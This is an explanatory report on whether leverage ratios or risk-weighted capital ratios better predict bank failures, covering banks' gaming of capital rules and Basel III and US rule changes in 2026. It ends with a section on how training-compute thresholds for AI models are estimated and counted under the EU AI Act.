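The choice of loss function matters more. The one used here weights the two error rates equally, and because fewer banks failed than survived, it counts one missed failure as much as about 1.8 false alarms. A supervisor who thinks the unexpected collapse of a $100 billion bank is far worse than that would choose a higher cutoff. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a leverage ratio of around 4% minimized the two kinds of error, but that guarding against failure at the world's largest banks required a ratio above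 7%. Half of the survivors were below 4.69%, so a 7% cutoff would have flagged at least half of them.

The leverage ratio signalled trouble at the Swiss bank UBS but not at the American bank Wachovia. UBS, which needed substantial state support, had a leverage ratio of only 1.7%, although the market value of its equity was high relative to its risk-weighted assets. Wachovia's leverage ratio was 5.6%, well above the cutoff. Large holdings of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) contributed to its downfall, and total assets don't reflect that kind of concentration.

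### The risk weights in the test

Haldane and Madouros present their test as a comparison between a simple measure and a complex one, and they expected banks of this size to use internal models. However, Aikman and colleagues point out that the risk-weighted capital ratios for 2005 and 2006 were reported under Basel I, which had only a few broad categories of credit risk. The data did not include Basel II's internal models for loans. Some banks did use their own models for losses in financial markets, as the 1996 amendment allowed, but for ordinary lending the test compared the leverage ratio with a measure that used a few fixed risk weights.

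In the simulation of corporate loans described earlier, Basel I was the simple rule, and it did well against an internal model. In the test on real banks, Basel I supplied the "complex" ratio that lost. Its credit weights were the same for every bank and did not change with each year's defaults, so they could not overfit recent data as an internal model can. They must have performed poorly for some other reason, such as being wrong about which assets were dangerous, or encouraging banks to collect assets with low weights. The result is a good reason to distrust those particular weights, but it is not evidence for the statistical argument for simplicity, which is that complex rules fail because more parameters have to be estimated from short samples.

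The 2008 data cannot show whether internal models would have done better or worse. Their finer risk weights might have separated Wachovia's subprime mortgages from safer ones, but weights estimated from the calm years before the crisis might have made the same banks look even stronger. Aikman and colleagues say this kind of exercise cannot test which would have happened.

### The opposite result for smaller US banks

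The same speech contains a second test, which popular versions of the claim tend to leave out. It covers about 8,500 US banks with deposits insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), most of them small and regional. From 2007 onwards, 442 of them entered receivership, in which the authorities take over a bank to wind it up. The ranking reversed in this test, with the risk-weighted ratio a significant predictor of failure at the 1% level and the leverage ratio not significant even at the 10% level.

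The regression with both ratios gives a stranger result, which the speech does not discuss. A higher risk-weighted ratio still went with fewer failures, but a higher leverage ratio went with more. The definitions of the two ratios suggest why:

Leverage ratio ÷ risk-weighted ratio = risk-weighted assets ÷ total assets

The right-hand side is the bank's average risk weight. Take two banks with risk-weighted ratios of 12%. The first has a leverage ratio of 6%, so its average risk weight is 50%. The second has a leverage ratio of 9%, so its average risk weight is 75%. The second bank has more equity per dollar of assets, but its assets are riskier by the official weights, and banks like it failed more often. For these banks, the weights contained useful information about risk. If anything, they differed too little between safe and risky assets. Regressions with two closely related ratios can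 give unstable coefficients, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its exact size.

Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets, and risk weights would detect these assets better than the leverage ratio would. Alternatively, the assets of small banks may be easier to assess, so risk weights may work better for those banks.

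To help choose between these, they tested whether complex methods work better on simple banks. They used five indicators similar to supervisors' CAMEL indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. For example, they measured asset quality by the share of loans with overdue payments and management by costs relative to income. They drew random samples of banks, varying the sample size, fitted a model with all five indicators to each sample, and used it to predict failures among about 4,300 other banks. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size and did the same with single-indicator models.

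With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted worse than every single-indicator model, and even worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failure. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than that assumption but still worse than liquidity alone. The five effects were very hard to estimate from the small samples because about 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 would typically contain only five failures.

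The test supports the general warning about fitting too many parameters to too few cases, but it does little to explain the reversal. Its only capital indicator was the risk-weighted ratio, so it did not test the leverage ratio. A real supervisor also has records on thousands of banks, not 100. The test suggests that one good indicator can be enough, but not which one a supervisor should use, because the one that performed best, liquid assets as a share of total assets, is almost the same measure that came joint last among the 11 indicators for the world's largest banks.

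Aikman and colleagues provide some evidence for the first explanation. In their sample of very large banks, the leverage ratio predicted failure relatively less well for American banks, which had a leverage requirement, than for foreign banks, most of which had none. Size cannot account for this difference, because all the banks in the sample were large.

Evidence from the United States alone suggests the opposite. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, analyzed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012, using each bank's figures from a year earlier and controlling for its loans, earnings, funding and parent company, as well as local economic conditions. Across all banks, models using either ratio predicted failure almost equally well. The leverage ratio did better among the largest 10% of banks, and the risk-weighted ratio did better among the rest.

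The difference is clearest when one ratio is added to a model that already contains the other. For the large banks, adding the leverage ratio improved the fit substantially (p = 0.0015), while adding the risk-weighted ratio barely improved it (p = 0.90). For the small banks, it was the leverage ratio that added nothing. All these banks were subject to a leverage requirement, so the requirement alone cannot explain why the leverage ratio predicted small-bank failures poorly. Yang suggests that large banks have more complicated portfolios, whose risks are harder to measure, and more scope to influence their own risk weights.

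In this study, though, "large" means the top tenth of American banks, which includes hundreds of institutions far smaller than UBS. Hardly any of the 100 largest failed. The study counted banks that the government rescued as survivors, whereas the earlier tests counted them as failures. A model using the leverage ratio identified only slightly more of the large-bank failures than one using the risk-weighted ratio, and in a robustness check with one averaged observation per bank, the leverage ratio was significant only at the 10% level.

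Yang also estimates that, across all banks, the probability of failure changes by about 1.4% with a one-point change in the leverage ratio and 1.1% with a one-point change in the risk-weighted ratio. This difference is weak evidence that the leverage ratio predicts failure better, because one point is a larger share of a typical leverage ratio. The average failing bank had a leverage ratio of 6.7% and a risk-weighted ratio of 8.5%, and raising each by a tenth of its own value has almost the same estimated effect.

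### One year ahead and two years ahead

The ranking also depends on how far ahead the supervisor is looking. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) studied US commercial banks from 1989 to 1993, when hundreds failed. It compared the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio, and capital divided by gross revenue. Revenue is as easy to look up as total assets, and it roughly adjusts for risk because banks usually demand higher returns on riskier loans.

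They ranked the banks by each ratio and counted the failures a supervisor would have missed by flagging only the lowest 10%. In the table, the second column of results covers banks that survived the first year and failed in the next.

| | Failures within one year | Failures in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 628 | 465 |
| Missed using the leverage ratio | 28 (4.5%) | 101 (21.7%) |
| Missed using the gross revenue ratio | 34 (5.4%) | 92 (19.8%) |
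| Missed using the risk-weighted ratio | 32 (5.1%) | 80 (17.2%) |

Within one year, the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio differed by four banks out of 628. In the second year, the leverage ratio missed 21 more failures than the risk-weighted ratio. False alarms were about 9% of the surviving banks in every case. Estrella and colleagues say the ratios performed similarly over both periods and conclude that the risk-weighted ratio is the most effective predictor over longer horizons. They recommend the simpler ratios as a cheap and timely backstop alongside more sophisticated measures.

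The two ratios nearly tied in the first year partly because many of the failing banks had already lost all their capital. Of the 628 banks that failed within a year, 231 had zero or negative capital when they reported their ratios. Dividing zero by total assets gives the same answer as dividing it by risk-weighted assets. Only 24 of the 465 banks that failed in the second year were in that position. The rest still had some capital, so it mattered more whether their assets were likely to produce losses later, which risk weights are supposed to measure.

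Yang found a similar pattern in the later crisis. On average, the banks that failed had lower risk-weighted ratios than the survivors throughout the six years before failure. Their leverage ratios fell below the survivors' only in the last two and a half to three years. Most of these banks were small, so the pattern is weak evidence about the very largest banks.

Different time horizons may also explain the reversal in the speech. Haldane and Madouros compared US banks' ratios at the end of 2006 with failures over more than five years. If the risk-weighted ratio predicts failures better over long horizons, at least for smaller banks, a test of that length would favour it. The test on the largest banks covered a shorter period, since most of the rescues took place within three years.

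In the older American data, both ratios predicted the failure of ordinary banks much better than either predicted which giant banks would need rescuing in 2008. On the scale that Aikman and colleagues used, where lower is better, flagging the lowest 10% of US banks by either ratio would have scored about −0.43 for failures within a year. For failures in the second year, the leverage ratio would have scored about −0.35 and the risk-weighted ratio about −0.37. For the largest banks in 2008, the leverage ratio had the better score, at −0.20.

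### Share prices, system-wide crises and Silicon Valley Bank

Yang summarizes two studies of banks in advanced economies around the 2008 crisis that used measures of distress other than failure. Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche found that better-capitalized banks had better stock returns during the crisis, and that the relationship was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio. Blundell-Wignall and Roulet found that the leverage ratio predicted a bank's distance to default, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. Distance to default is an estimate of how far a bank's assets would have to fall before they no longer covered its debts. Both results are consistent with those for the largest banks, but they come from the same crisis, and a falling share price is a much milder event than a failure.

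Mayes and Stremmel covered a longer period, with US failures from 1992 to 2012, and found that the leverage ratio performed slightly better. Of the four American results, one slightly favours the leverage ratio, one favours the risk-weighted ratio, and two depend on the horizon or the size of the bank. Differences in samples and methods could easily produce this spread if the two ratios were about equally informative for most American banks.

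A measure can help show which banks are most likely to fail in a crisis without helping to predict the crisis itself. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) examined 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013 and found that the ratio of bank capital to total assets had no value in predicting system-wide crises, though countries with better-capitalized banks recovered faster from the recessions that followed. The study could not compare this ratio with risk-weighted ratios over the whole period, because international risk-weighted ratios date only from 1988, but its result still limits the case for the leverage ratio.

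Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though both ratios had looked healthy. At the end of 2022, its parent company reported a leverage ratio of about 8% and a risk-weighted ratio of about 15%, both far above the regulatory minimum and the best cutoffs from 2008. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules allowed it to record many of these bonds at cost, so about $15 billion of losses did not reduce its reported equity of roughly $16 billion. Subtracting those losses would have left a leverage ratio below 1%. Alarmed depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

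Both ratios failed to show the danger because they have the same numerator. Better credit-risk weights would not have corrected the error, since the bonds carried little risk of default, and neither would abandoning weights. The risk-weighted ratio looked more reassuring because such bonds have low weights. But with either ratio, a supervisor would have needed to revalue the bonds, or look at how quickly depositors could leave, to see the danger.

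The popular claim is therefore true within narrow limits. For banks with more than $100 billion in assets, the leverage ratio in 2006 predicted failure or rescue over the next three years better than Basel I's risk-weighted ratio did. It was still a mediocre predictor, missing about a quarter of the failures and wrongly flagging a third of the survivors. For smaller American banks, the two ratios predicted failure about equally well a year ahead, and the risk-weighted ratio was usually better beyond that. Nearly all the evidence for the leverage ratio's advantage among very large banks comes from a single crisis, when most such banks outside the United States had no leverage requirement.

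## What happens when a measure becomes a rule

Most of the very large banks in the 2008 data had chosen their leverage ratios freely, because few countries set a minimum. A supervisor could therefore take a low ratio as a sign that a bank's managers preferred to borrow heavily. Once the law sets a minimum, managers with that preference have to meet it too, and they look for ways to recover the lost profit. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to collapse once officials relied on them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

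Banks can respond to a capital rule by changing what they own or what they report. A leverage rule requires the same capital for every dollar of assets, so it mainly gives banks a reason to change what they own. A rule based on internal models also gives them a reason to change what they report, because they supply the risk estimates.

### Riskier assets under a leverage rule

Suppose a bank with assets of 100 sells government bonds worth 10 and lends the money to companies. Under a leverage requirement of 3%, it needs equity of 3 before and after the switch, and the loans pay more interest. Under a risk-weighted requirement of 8.5%, with weights of 0% for the bonds and 100% for the loans, it would need another 0.85 of equity after the switch. A leverage rule removes this penalty on risk only where it binds, meaning that it requires more capital than the bank's other rules.

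Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, studied how much this matters, first with a theoretical model. A bank divides its money between a fairly safe asset and a risky one, and must meet the higher of the two capital requirements. Occasionally a shock hits both assets at once, and the risk weights do not fully cover it. When the leverage rule binds, the bank buys more of the risky asset if equity is expensive enough. With the figures they consider reasonable, this happens once the required return on equity is just over 0.3%, so nearly any real bank would buy more.

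Two things limit the extra risk in the model. If the bank buys too much of the risky asset, the risk-weighted requirement exceeds the leverage requirement, and taking more risk again requires more equity. The shareholders also have more of their own money at stake, so they bear losses that would otherwise have fallen on depositors or the state. The bank therefore becomes no more likely to fail, and depositors usually lose less if it does. But when the leverage requirement is barely above the risk-weighted one, the bank takes more risk while adding almost no equity, and depositors' expected losses rise.

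Acosta Smith and colleagues tested the model with data on 655 EU banks from 2005 to 2014. In December 2009, the Basel Committee announced its plan for a leverage ratio, with 3% as the likely minimum. The researchers compared how banks below 3% and banks above it changed after the announcement. They measured risk-taking by risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets, which averaged about 50%. In the banks below 3%, this share rose by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. The increase was larger for banks further below the minimum, at about 1.1 points for a bank with a leverage ratio of 2.5% and 3.4 points for one at 1.5%.

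These banks also raised their leverage ratios by 0.4 to 1.1 points more than they otherwise would have. A bank that goes from 2% to 3% increases its equity by half. The estimated shift in its assets, about 2.3 points, would raise its risk-weighted assets from, say, 50 to 52.3, or by less than 5%. Acosta Smith and colleagues used 252 cases of bank distress to estimate how each change affects the chance of distress, then simulated minimum leverage ratios of 3%, 4% and 5%. The chance of distress fell under all three minimums, even when they assumed three times as much extra risk-taking.

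The weakest part of the study is its measure of risk, which depends on the official weights. A bank that replaces a sound corporate borrower with a shaky one at the same weight takes more risk without changing the ratio, so the true shift may have been larger. The 3% minimum was also still only planned in those years, although the banks' behaviour suggests that they had begun to prepare for it. Banks that fell short of the new risk-weighted requirements reduced their share of risk-weighted assets by 0.3 to 1.7 points. This estimate is less robust, but it supports the idea that banks respond to whichever rule constrains them.

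### Low estimates under internal models

A bank that uses internal models can lower its capital requirement without selling anything. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied Germany's introduction of these models for loans in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones chose to use them. These banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years each had some loans under internal models and others under the standardized approach.

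Suppose two of the 45 banks lend to the same company, and both must estimate the probability that it will default within a year. One bank's supervisor has approved its model, so a lower estimate reduces the capital it must hold. The other bank is still waiting for approval, so its estimate doesn't affect its required capital. The two estimates should be about the same, since a German company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. But the estimates that affected required capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, that reduces required capital by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

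The banks do not seem to have believed their own estimates, since they charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates. Losses on those loans were also similar or higher. The gap was widest where a low estimate was most valuable: at banks short of capital, at banks with a large share of their business in lending, and for the safest borrowers. Required capital rises steeply with the default rate when that rate is low, so a small reduction in the estimate saves a bank the most capital on loans to the safest borrowers.

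The simulations by Aikman and colleagues showed that an honest internal model can require too little capital after a few calm years. The German comparison largely rules out this explanation, because both estimates concern the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues also calculate that the 45 banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if their requirements had been based on actual default rates instead of their estimates. This figure is weaker evidence because the data, from 2008 to 2012, include a recession, so some of the gap could be bad luck. However, the same banks' estimates for loans still awaiting approval had no such bias.

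Behn and colleagues found that banks' default estimates were too low for new loans, but did not find that banks lowered the estimates on existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach. In 2010, actual defaults exceeded the estimates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that loan officers had less incentive to record an unfavourable impression of a borrower when doing so would raise the capital charge. Behn and colleagues liken this to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not about fraud. Even if a supervisor had approved an accurate model, its accuracy could have declined as banks began to use it for capital requirements.

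They concede that other interpretations are possible. Banks had to start with the portfolios that had the best data, so the approved portfolios were not a random sample, though comparing loans to the same company removes much of this problem. They also cite three other studies that found similar results in different settings. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and the savings in capital went to the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

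Banks adapted to the rule in both studies. The European banks took slightly more risk but had much more equity to cover it, while the German banks had less capital against loans that were at least as risky.

### The reversal in North America

*The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of Goodhart's law in the 2008 crisis. It studied 76 banks with more than $100 billion in assets and checked how well each bank's ratios in 2006 predicted its failure. The leverage ratio was the best single predictor, and the risk-weighted ratio, which regulators had enforced everywhere, was the worst. In most of the world, where the leverage ratio had not been regulated before the crisis, it predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio, but in North America, where it had been regulated, it did worse.

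Goodhart's law would explain this pattern. Regulators had made the risk-weighted ratio a target in both regions, but had made the leverage ratio a target in only one. The leverage ratio lost its lead over the risk-weighted ratio in that region. The smaller US banks in Haldane and Madouros's test, which also had to meet a leverage requirement, showed the same reversal.

But Buckmann and colleagues note that the two regions may have faced different risks. American banks, for example, had large holdings of subprime mortgages. A minimum can also weaken a predictor without any gaming. If it forces the most indebted banks to raise their ratios, the differences between banks become smaller and less informative. The sample of 76 banks also includes few North American failures from which to judge. There is also some evidence against the idea that a requirement weakens a predictor. Yang found that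 the leverage ratio was the better predictor among the largest tenth of American banks, all of which had to meet a leverage requirement.

The regional comparison is therefore weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than the European and German studies, which followed banks as the rules changed. It still suggests that the leverage ratio would predict failures less well now, when most large banks must meet a minimum, than it did in 2008.

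### Combining several measures

If banks adapt to any single measure, a supervisor can require them to meet several at once, so that a bank that improves one ratio at the expense of another still fails a test. Buckmann and colleagues tested a rule that flags a bank if its leverage ratio, risk-weighted ratio or net stable funding ratio falls below its threshold. The net stable funding ratio compares a bank's stable funding, such as ordinary deposits, with the amount it needs for its long-term assets.

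They chose a target hit rate and searched for the thresholds that reached it with the fewest false alarms. Up to a hit rate of 80%, the combination did no better than the leverage ratio alone, but above that it produced fewer false alarms. The table shows the thresholds needed to catch 85% of the failures.

| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Net stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ratio used alone | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |
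| All three used together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |

Each threshold in the combination is lower than it would have to be alone. That helps if tight requirements are costly, and it should also reduce the pressure on banks to game any one of them. The threshold for the risk-weighted ratio is very low, at 5.52%. The median bank in Aikman and colleagues' similar sample had a ratio of about 8.2%, so few banks can have been below the threshold. The leverage and funding ratios must have accounted for most of the banks flagged, while the risk-weighted ratio caught a few extreme cases.

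A combination of measures cannot do worse than its best single measure on the data used to choose the thresholds, because the search can set the other thresholds so low that they flag no banks. Some of the combination's advantage is therefore automatic, and three thresholds can overfit a sample of 76 banks more easily than one. Buckmann and colleagues report that the results broadly held with data from 2005, and they also ran tests on banks left out of the fitting. But the 2005 data relate to the same crisis, and a different crisis might require different thresholds.

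Aikman and colleagues combined measures into a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. Doctors use similar trees to decide quickly which patients need urgent care. The tree for banks uses four of the five best single indicators from Aikman and colleagues' earlier test: the leverage ratio, the amount of wholesale funding, loans divided by deposits, and the market value of equity divided by risk-weighted assets. The researchers took the cutoffs from that test and chose the order of the questions by economic reasoning. A bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15% gets a red flag immediately, and the other banks go on to the next question.

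In a tree, unlike in a regression, a good score on one indicator cannot make up for a bad score on another. UBS's high market value could have offset its very low leverage ratio in a weighted sum, but in the tree UBS got a red flag at the first question because of that ratio. Wachovia's leverage ratio was high enough to pass the first question, and it ended with a green flag, although the bank failed. A tree also handles missing data well, since a bank may never reach the question that needs them. And a supervisor can explain to a bank why it was flagged.

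The tree caught 82% of the failures, with false alarms for 50% of the survivors. Aikman and colleagues consider its performance comparable to that of regressions, which need more information. Its improvement over the leverage ratio alone, which caught 74% of failures with false alarms for 35% of survivors, is less obvious. If those rates held for all 42 failures and 74 survivors, the tree would catch about three more failures than the leverage ratio and wrongly flag about 11 more survivors. On the loss function that weights the two error rates equally, it would score −0.16, which is worse than the leverage ratio's −0.20. A supervisor should prefer the tree only if missing a failure is worse than three or four false alarms. That may well be true for banks of this size, because a false alarm leads to some extra scrutiny, while a missed failure can lead to a public rescue.

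Both methods concern prediction. The economist Jürg Blum made a different argument for combining measures in 2008, which concerns honesty. As Acosta Smith and colleagues summarize it, a capital ratio that ignores risk can make banks more stable because it reduces their incentive to conceal how risky they are. A simplified version shows why. A bank gains by understating its risk if

c × (K − R) > p × F

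where K is the capital it would need if it reported honestly, R is the capital it needs after understating its risk, c is the extra yearly cost of equity compared with borrowing, p is the chance that the supervisor catches it, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, a true average risk weight of 60% and a capital requirement of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets. If it reports honestly, it needs capital of 5.1. If it reports an average weight of 20%, it needs only 1.7 and saves 3.4. With an added leverage requirement of 3% of total assets, the bank needs at least 3 whatever it reports, so understating its risk saves only 2.1. The expected penalty needed to keep it honest therefore falls by 38%. This is useful when supervisors struggle to detect misreporting, as they evidently did in Germany.

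The drawback is that a truly safe bank also has to meet the floor. If its average weight really is 20%, it must have capital of 3 where 1.7 would have been enough, which gives it a reason to buy riskier assets. Kiema and Jokivuolle find that a leverage requirement can push low-risk banks toward riskier assets. They also find that it can make banks more stable if models have rated some loans wrongly, because banks then have more capital when those loans go bad.

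### The leverage backstop and the output floor

The final Basel III rules combine three calculations. A bank may use its internal models, but the output floor stops the risk-weighted assets they produce from counting as less than 72.5% of the standardized result. Separately, its capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure, which consists of its assets and certain off-balance-sheet commitments. With the basic 8.5% requirement for the main type of capital, including a buffer that banks can draw on in bad times, the amount a bank needs is the largest of:

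- 8.5% × risk-weighted assets according to its internal models
- 8.5% × 72.5% × risk-weighted assets under the standardized approach
- 3% × total exposure

Which of these binds depends on the bank. The table shows three invented banks, each with a total exposure of 100.

| | Bank C | Bank D | Bank E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, standardized | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Risk-weighted assets, internal models | 50 | 30 | 20 |
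| Capital needed under internal models | **4.25** | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Capital needed under the output floor | 3.70 | **3.70** | 1.85 |
| Capital needed under the leverage ratio | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |

Bank C's models determine its capital requirement because their results are close to the standardized ones. Bank D's models halve its risk-weighted assets, but the floor limits how much this reduces its requirement. Bank E has mostly low-risk assets, so the leverage ratio determines its requirement.

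The output floor targets large discrepancies, so it would miss much of the German misreporting. A bank whose honest estimates matched the standardized result could reduce its requirement by 17.5% and stay well above the floor.

On these figures, the leverage ratio binds when a bank's average risk weight, after applying the output floor, is below 3 ÷ 8.5, or about 35%. In Acosta Smith and colleagues' data, the average risk weight was about 50% in the EU but about 28% for the average Swedish bank. Sweden's financial supervisor warned in 2015 that a binding leverage requirement could leave the country with "a smaller, but riskier banking system".

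### Bank rules in 2026

In 2014, US regulators set a requirement above 3% for the largest banks, called the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio. From 2018, the biggest banking groups needed capital of more than 5% of total exposure to pay dividends and bonuses freely, and the insured banks they own needed 6% to count as well capitalized. In November 2025, the three federal agencies that regulate bank capital (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC) approved lower requirements, which took effect on April 1, 2026.

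The new rule keeps the 3% minimum but replaces the fixed buffer of 2 percentage points. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the buffer now equals half of the group's "Method 1 surcharge", an extra risk-weighted requirement that reflects a bank's size and importance to the financial system. A group with a surcharge of 2% therefore needs 4% instead of 5%. The buffer for these groups' banks cannot exceed 1%, so those banks need at most 4% instead of 6%.

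The officials' reason was the incentive that Acosta Smith and colleagues studied. In the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), the agencies argue that a leverage requirement should be a backstop, because if it regularly binds, a bank can replace a low-risk asset with a high-risk one without needing more capital. They are particularly concerned that large banks would withdraw from trading US government bonds, which are safe but earn little, and that this could disrupt the market in a crisis. They still consider a leverage requirement useful where risk is hard to measure, and cite the study by Estrella and colleagues as evidence that the two kinds of ratio provide complementary information.

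The old leverage requirement of 6% bound so often because it exceeded the risk-weighted requirement of 8.5% for any bank with an average risk weight below 71%. At 4%, the leverage requirement binds only below 47%. A bank with assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 60% previously needed capital of 6. It now needs 5.1, set by the risk-weighted requirement.

American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* says the change reduces required capital by less than 2% for the largest groups but by 28% for some of their subsidiary banks. The Federal Reserve's board approved it by five votes to two. The European evidence does not fully support the agencies' case. It suggests that the safety gained from extra capital far outweighs the extra risk-taking, at least in simulations with minimums of up to 5%. But that study measured the distress of individual banks, not whether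 they would keep trading government bonds in a panic, which was a large part of the agencies' argument.

The risk-weighted rules for large American banks are also changing. Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, say the agencies' first attempt to implement the last part of Basel III, in July 2023, was widely criticized for going beyond the international standard. The agencies published a revised set of three proposals on March 19, 2026. The largest banks currently calculate their risk-weighted requirement twice, once with the standardized approach and once with internal models, and Mondaq's *Loosening the reins* explains that the higher result applies. This is in effect an output floor of about 100%, because a model can raise a bank's requirement but cannot reduce it below the standardized result.

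According to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), banks with at least $700 billion in assets would make a single calculation under the main proposal. The regulator would set the weights used for loans. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* says the proposal would end the use of internal models for credit risk and operational risk, which includes losses from fraud and system failures. Banks could still use models for market risk, with no output floor. The proposal would therefore make the German kind of misreporting impossible for loans, but banks would keep some discretion over their trading.

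The proposal aims to make capital rules more sensitive to risk, reduce the burden on banks and increase consistency between them (OCC, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official who led the work, called the current double calculation duplicative, Banking Dive reports. The agencies expect required capital to fall modestly once changes to their stress tests are included, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). They asked for comments by June 18, 2026. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and banking agencies announce sweeping overhaul of bank capital rules* says the final rules would take effect two quarters after adoption.

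American policy is moving away from both its crudest and its most complex measures. The agencies have loosened the leverage ratio and propose to abandon internal models for loans. They would rely more on fixed risk weights, with more categories than Basel I had.

Britain and the EU are keeping internal models for many loans and adding the output floor. In a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Giannetti (2026) describes the British version of the final Basel III rules as broadly neutral for total capital. In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the start by a year, to January 1, 2027, citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans. The output floor is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain had already dealt with a problem like the one American officials described. In 2016 the Bank of England let banks exclude their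 central bank deposits from the leverage calculation, so that the rule would not discourage them from holding the safest assets. It later raised the minimum leverage ratio from 3% to 3.25% to compensate.

The EU's version, known as CRR III, has applied since January 1, 2025. However, the European Commission postponed its new rules for market risk so that European banks would not face them before their American competitors. The EU's output floor started at 50% and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level of 55%, Bank D in the example above would need capital of 2.8 under the floor, so the 3% leverage ratio would bind instead. At 60%, the level planned for 2027, the floor would require slightly more than 3 and would become the binding requirement.

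## How compute thresholds work and where they are set

A compute threshold starts from a figure that the developer has to estimate, often before training the model, whereas capital ratios start from a bank's audited accounts. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no standardized method of measuring training compute. The EU and three American states have still built laws around it, and they do not all count the same operations.

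### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numerical settings that training adjusts. For a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two steps of training. The computer first runs the model forwards to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those P should be the number of parameters in use.

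Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.0 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept a second method, based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the share of that speed the developer achieves. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, 10,000 of these chips would need about 24 days to train the invented model.

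The number of parameters alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on about 11 times as many tokens. Only the smaller model is above the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above it, without exceeding the permitted error. Heim and Koessler do not consider the exact method critical, because the compute used for pre-training has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is about ten weeks of growth. This is a good reason not to worry about precision when setting a threshold, but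 the error still matters to a developer whose model is close to one.

### Which operations count

The AI Act counts the compute used in all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before release. These include pre-training, the large initial training run on a huge general collection of data; fine-tuning, later training for particular tasks or behaviour; and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best 10, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100.

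The guidelines let developers leave out the compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. They also exclude the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as those that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, and the compute used to train the parent does not count. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is also excluded, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

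These details can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second model of the same size then generates 5 trillion tokens of practice material. This adds 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because generating text requires only the forward step, at two operations per parameter per token. Training the first model on the best tenth of the material adds another 0.3 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the developer had made the practice material public, it could have left out the compute used to generate it and reported 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

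Heim and Koessler would count only the 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations used for pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training compute. They also say that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Finally, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and recalculating the total each time would be a heavy burden.

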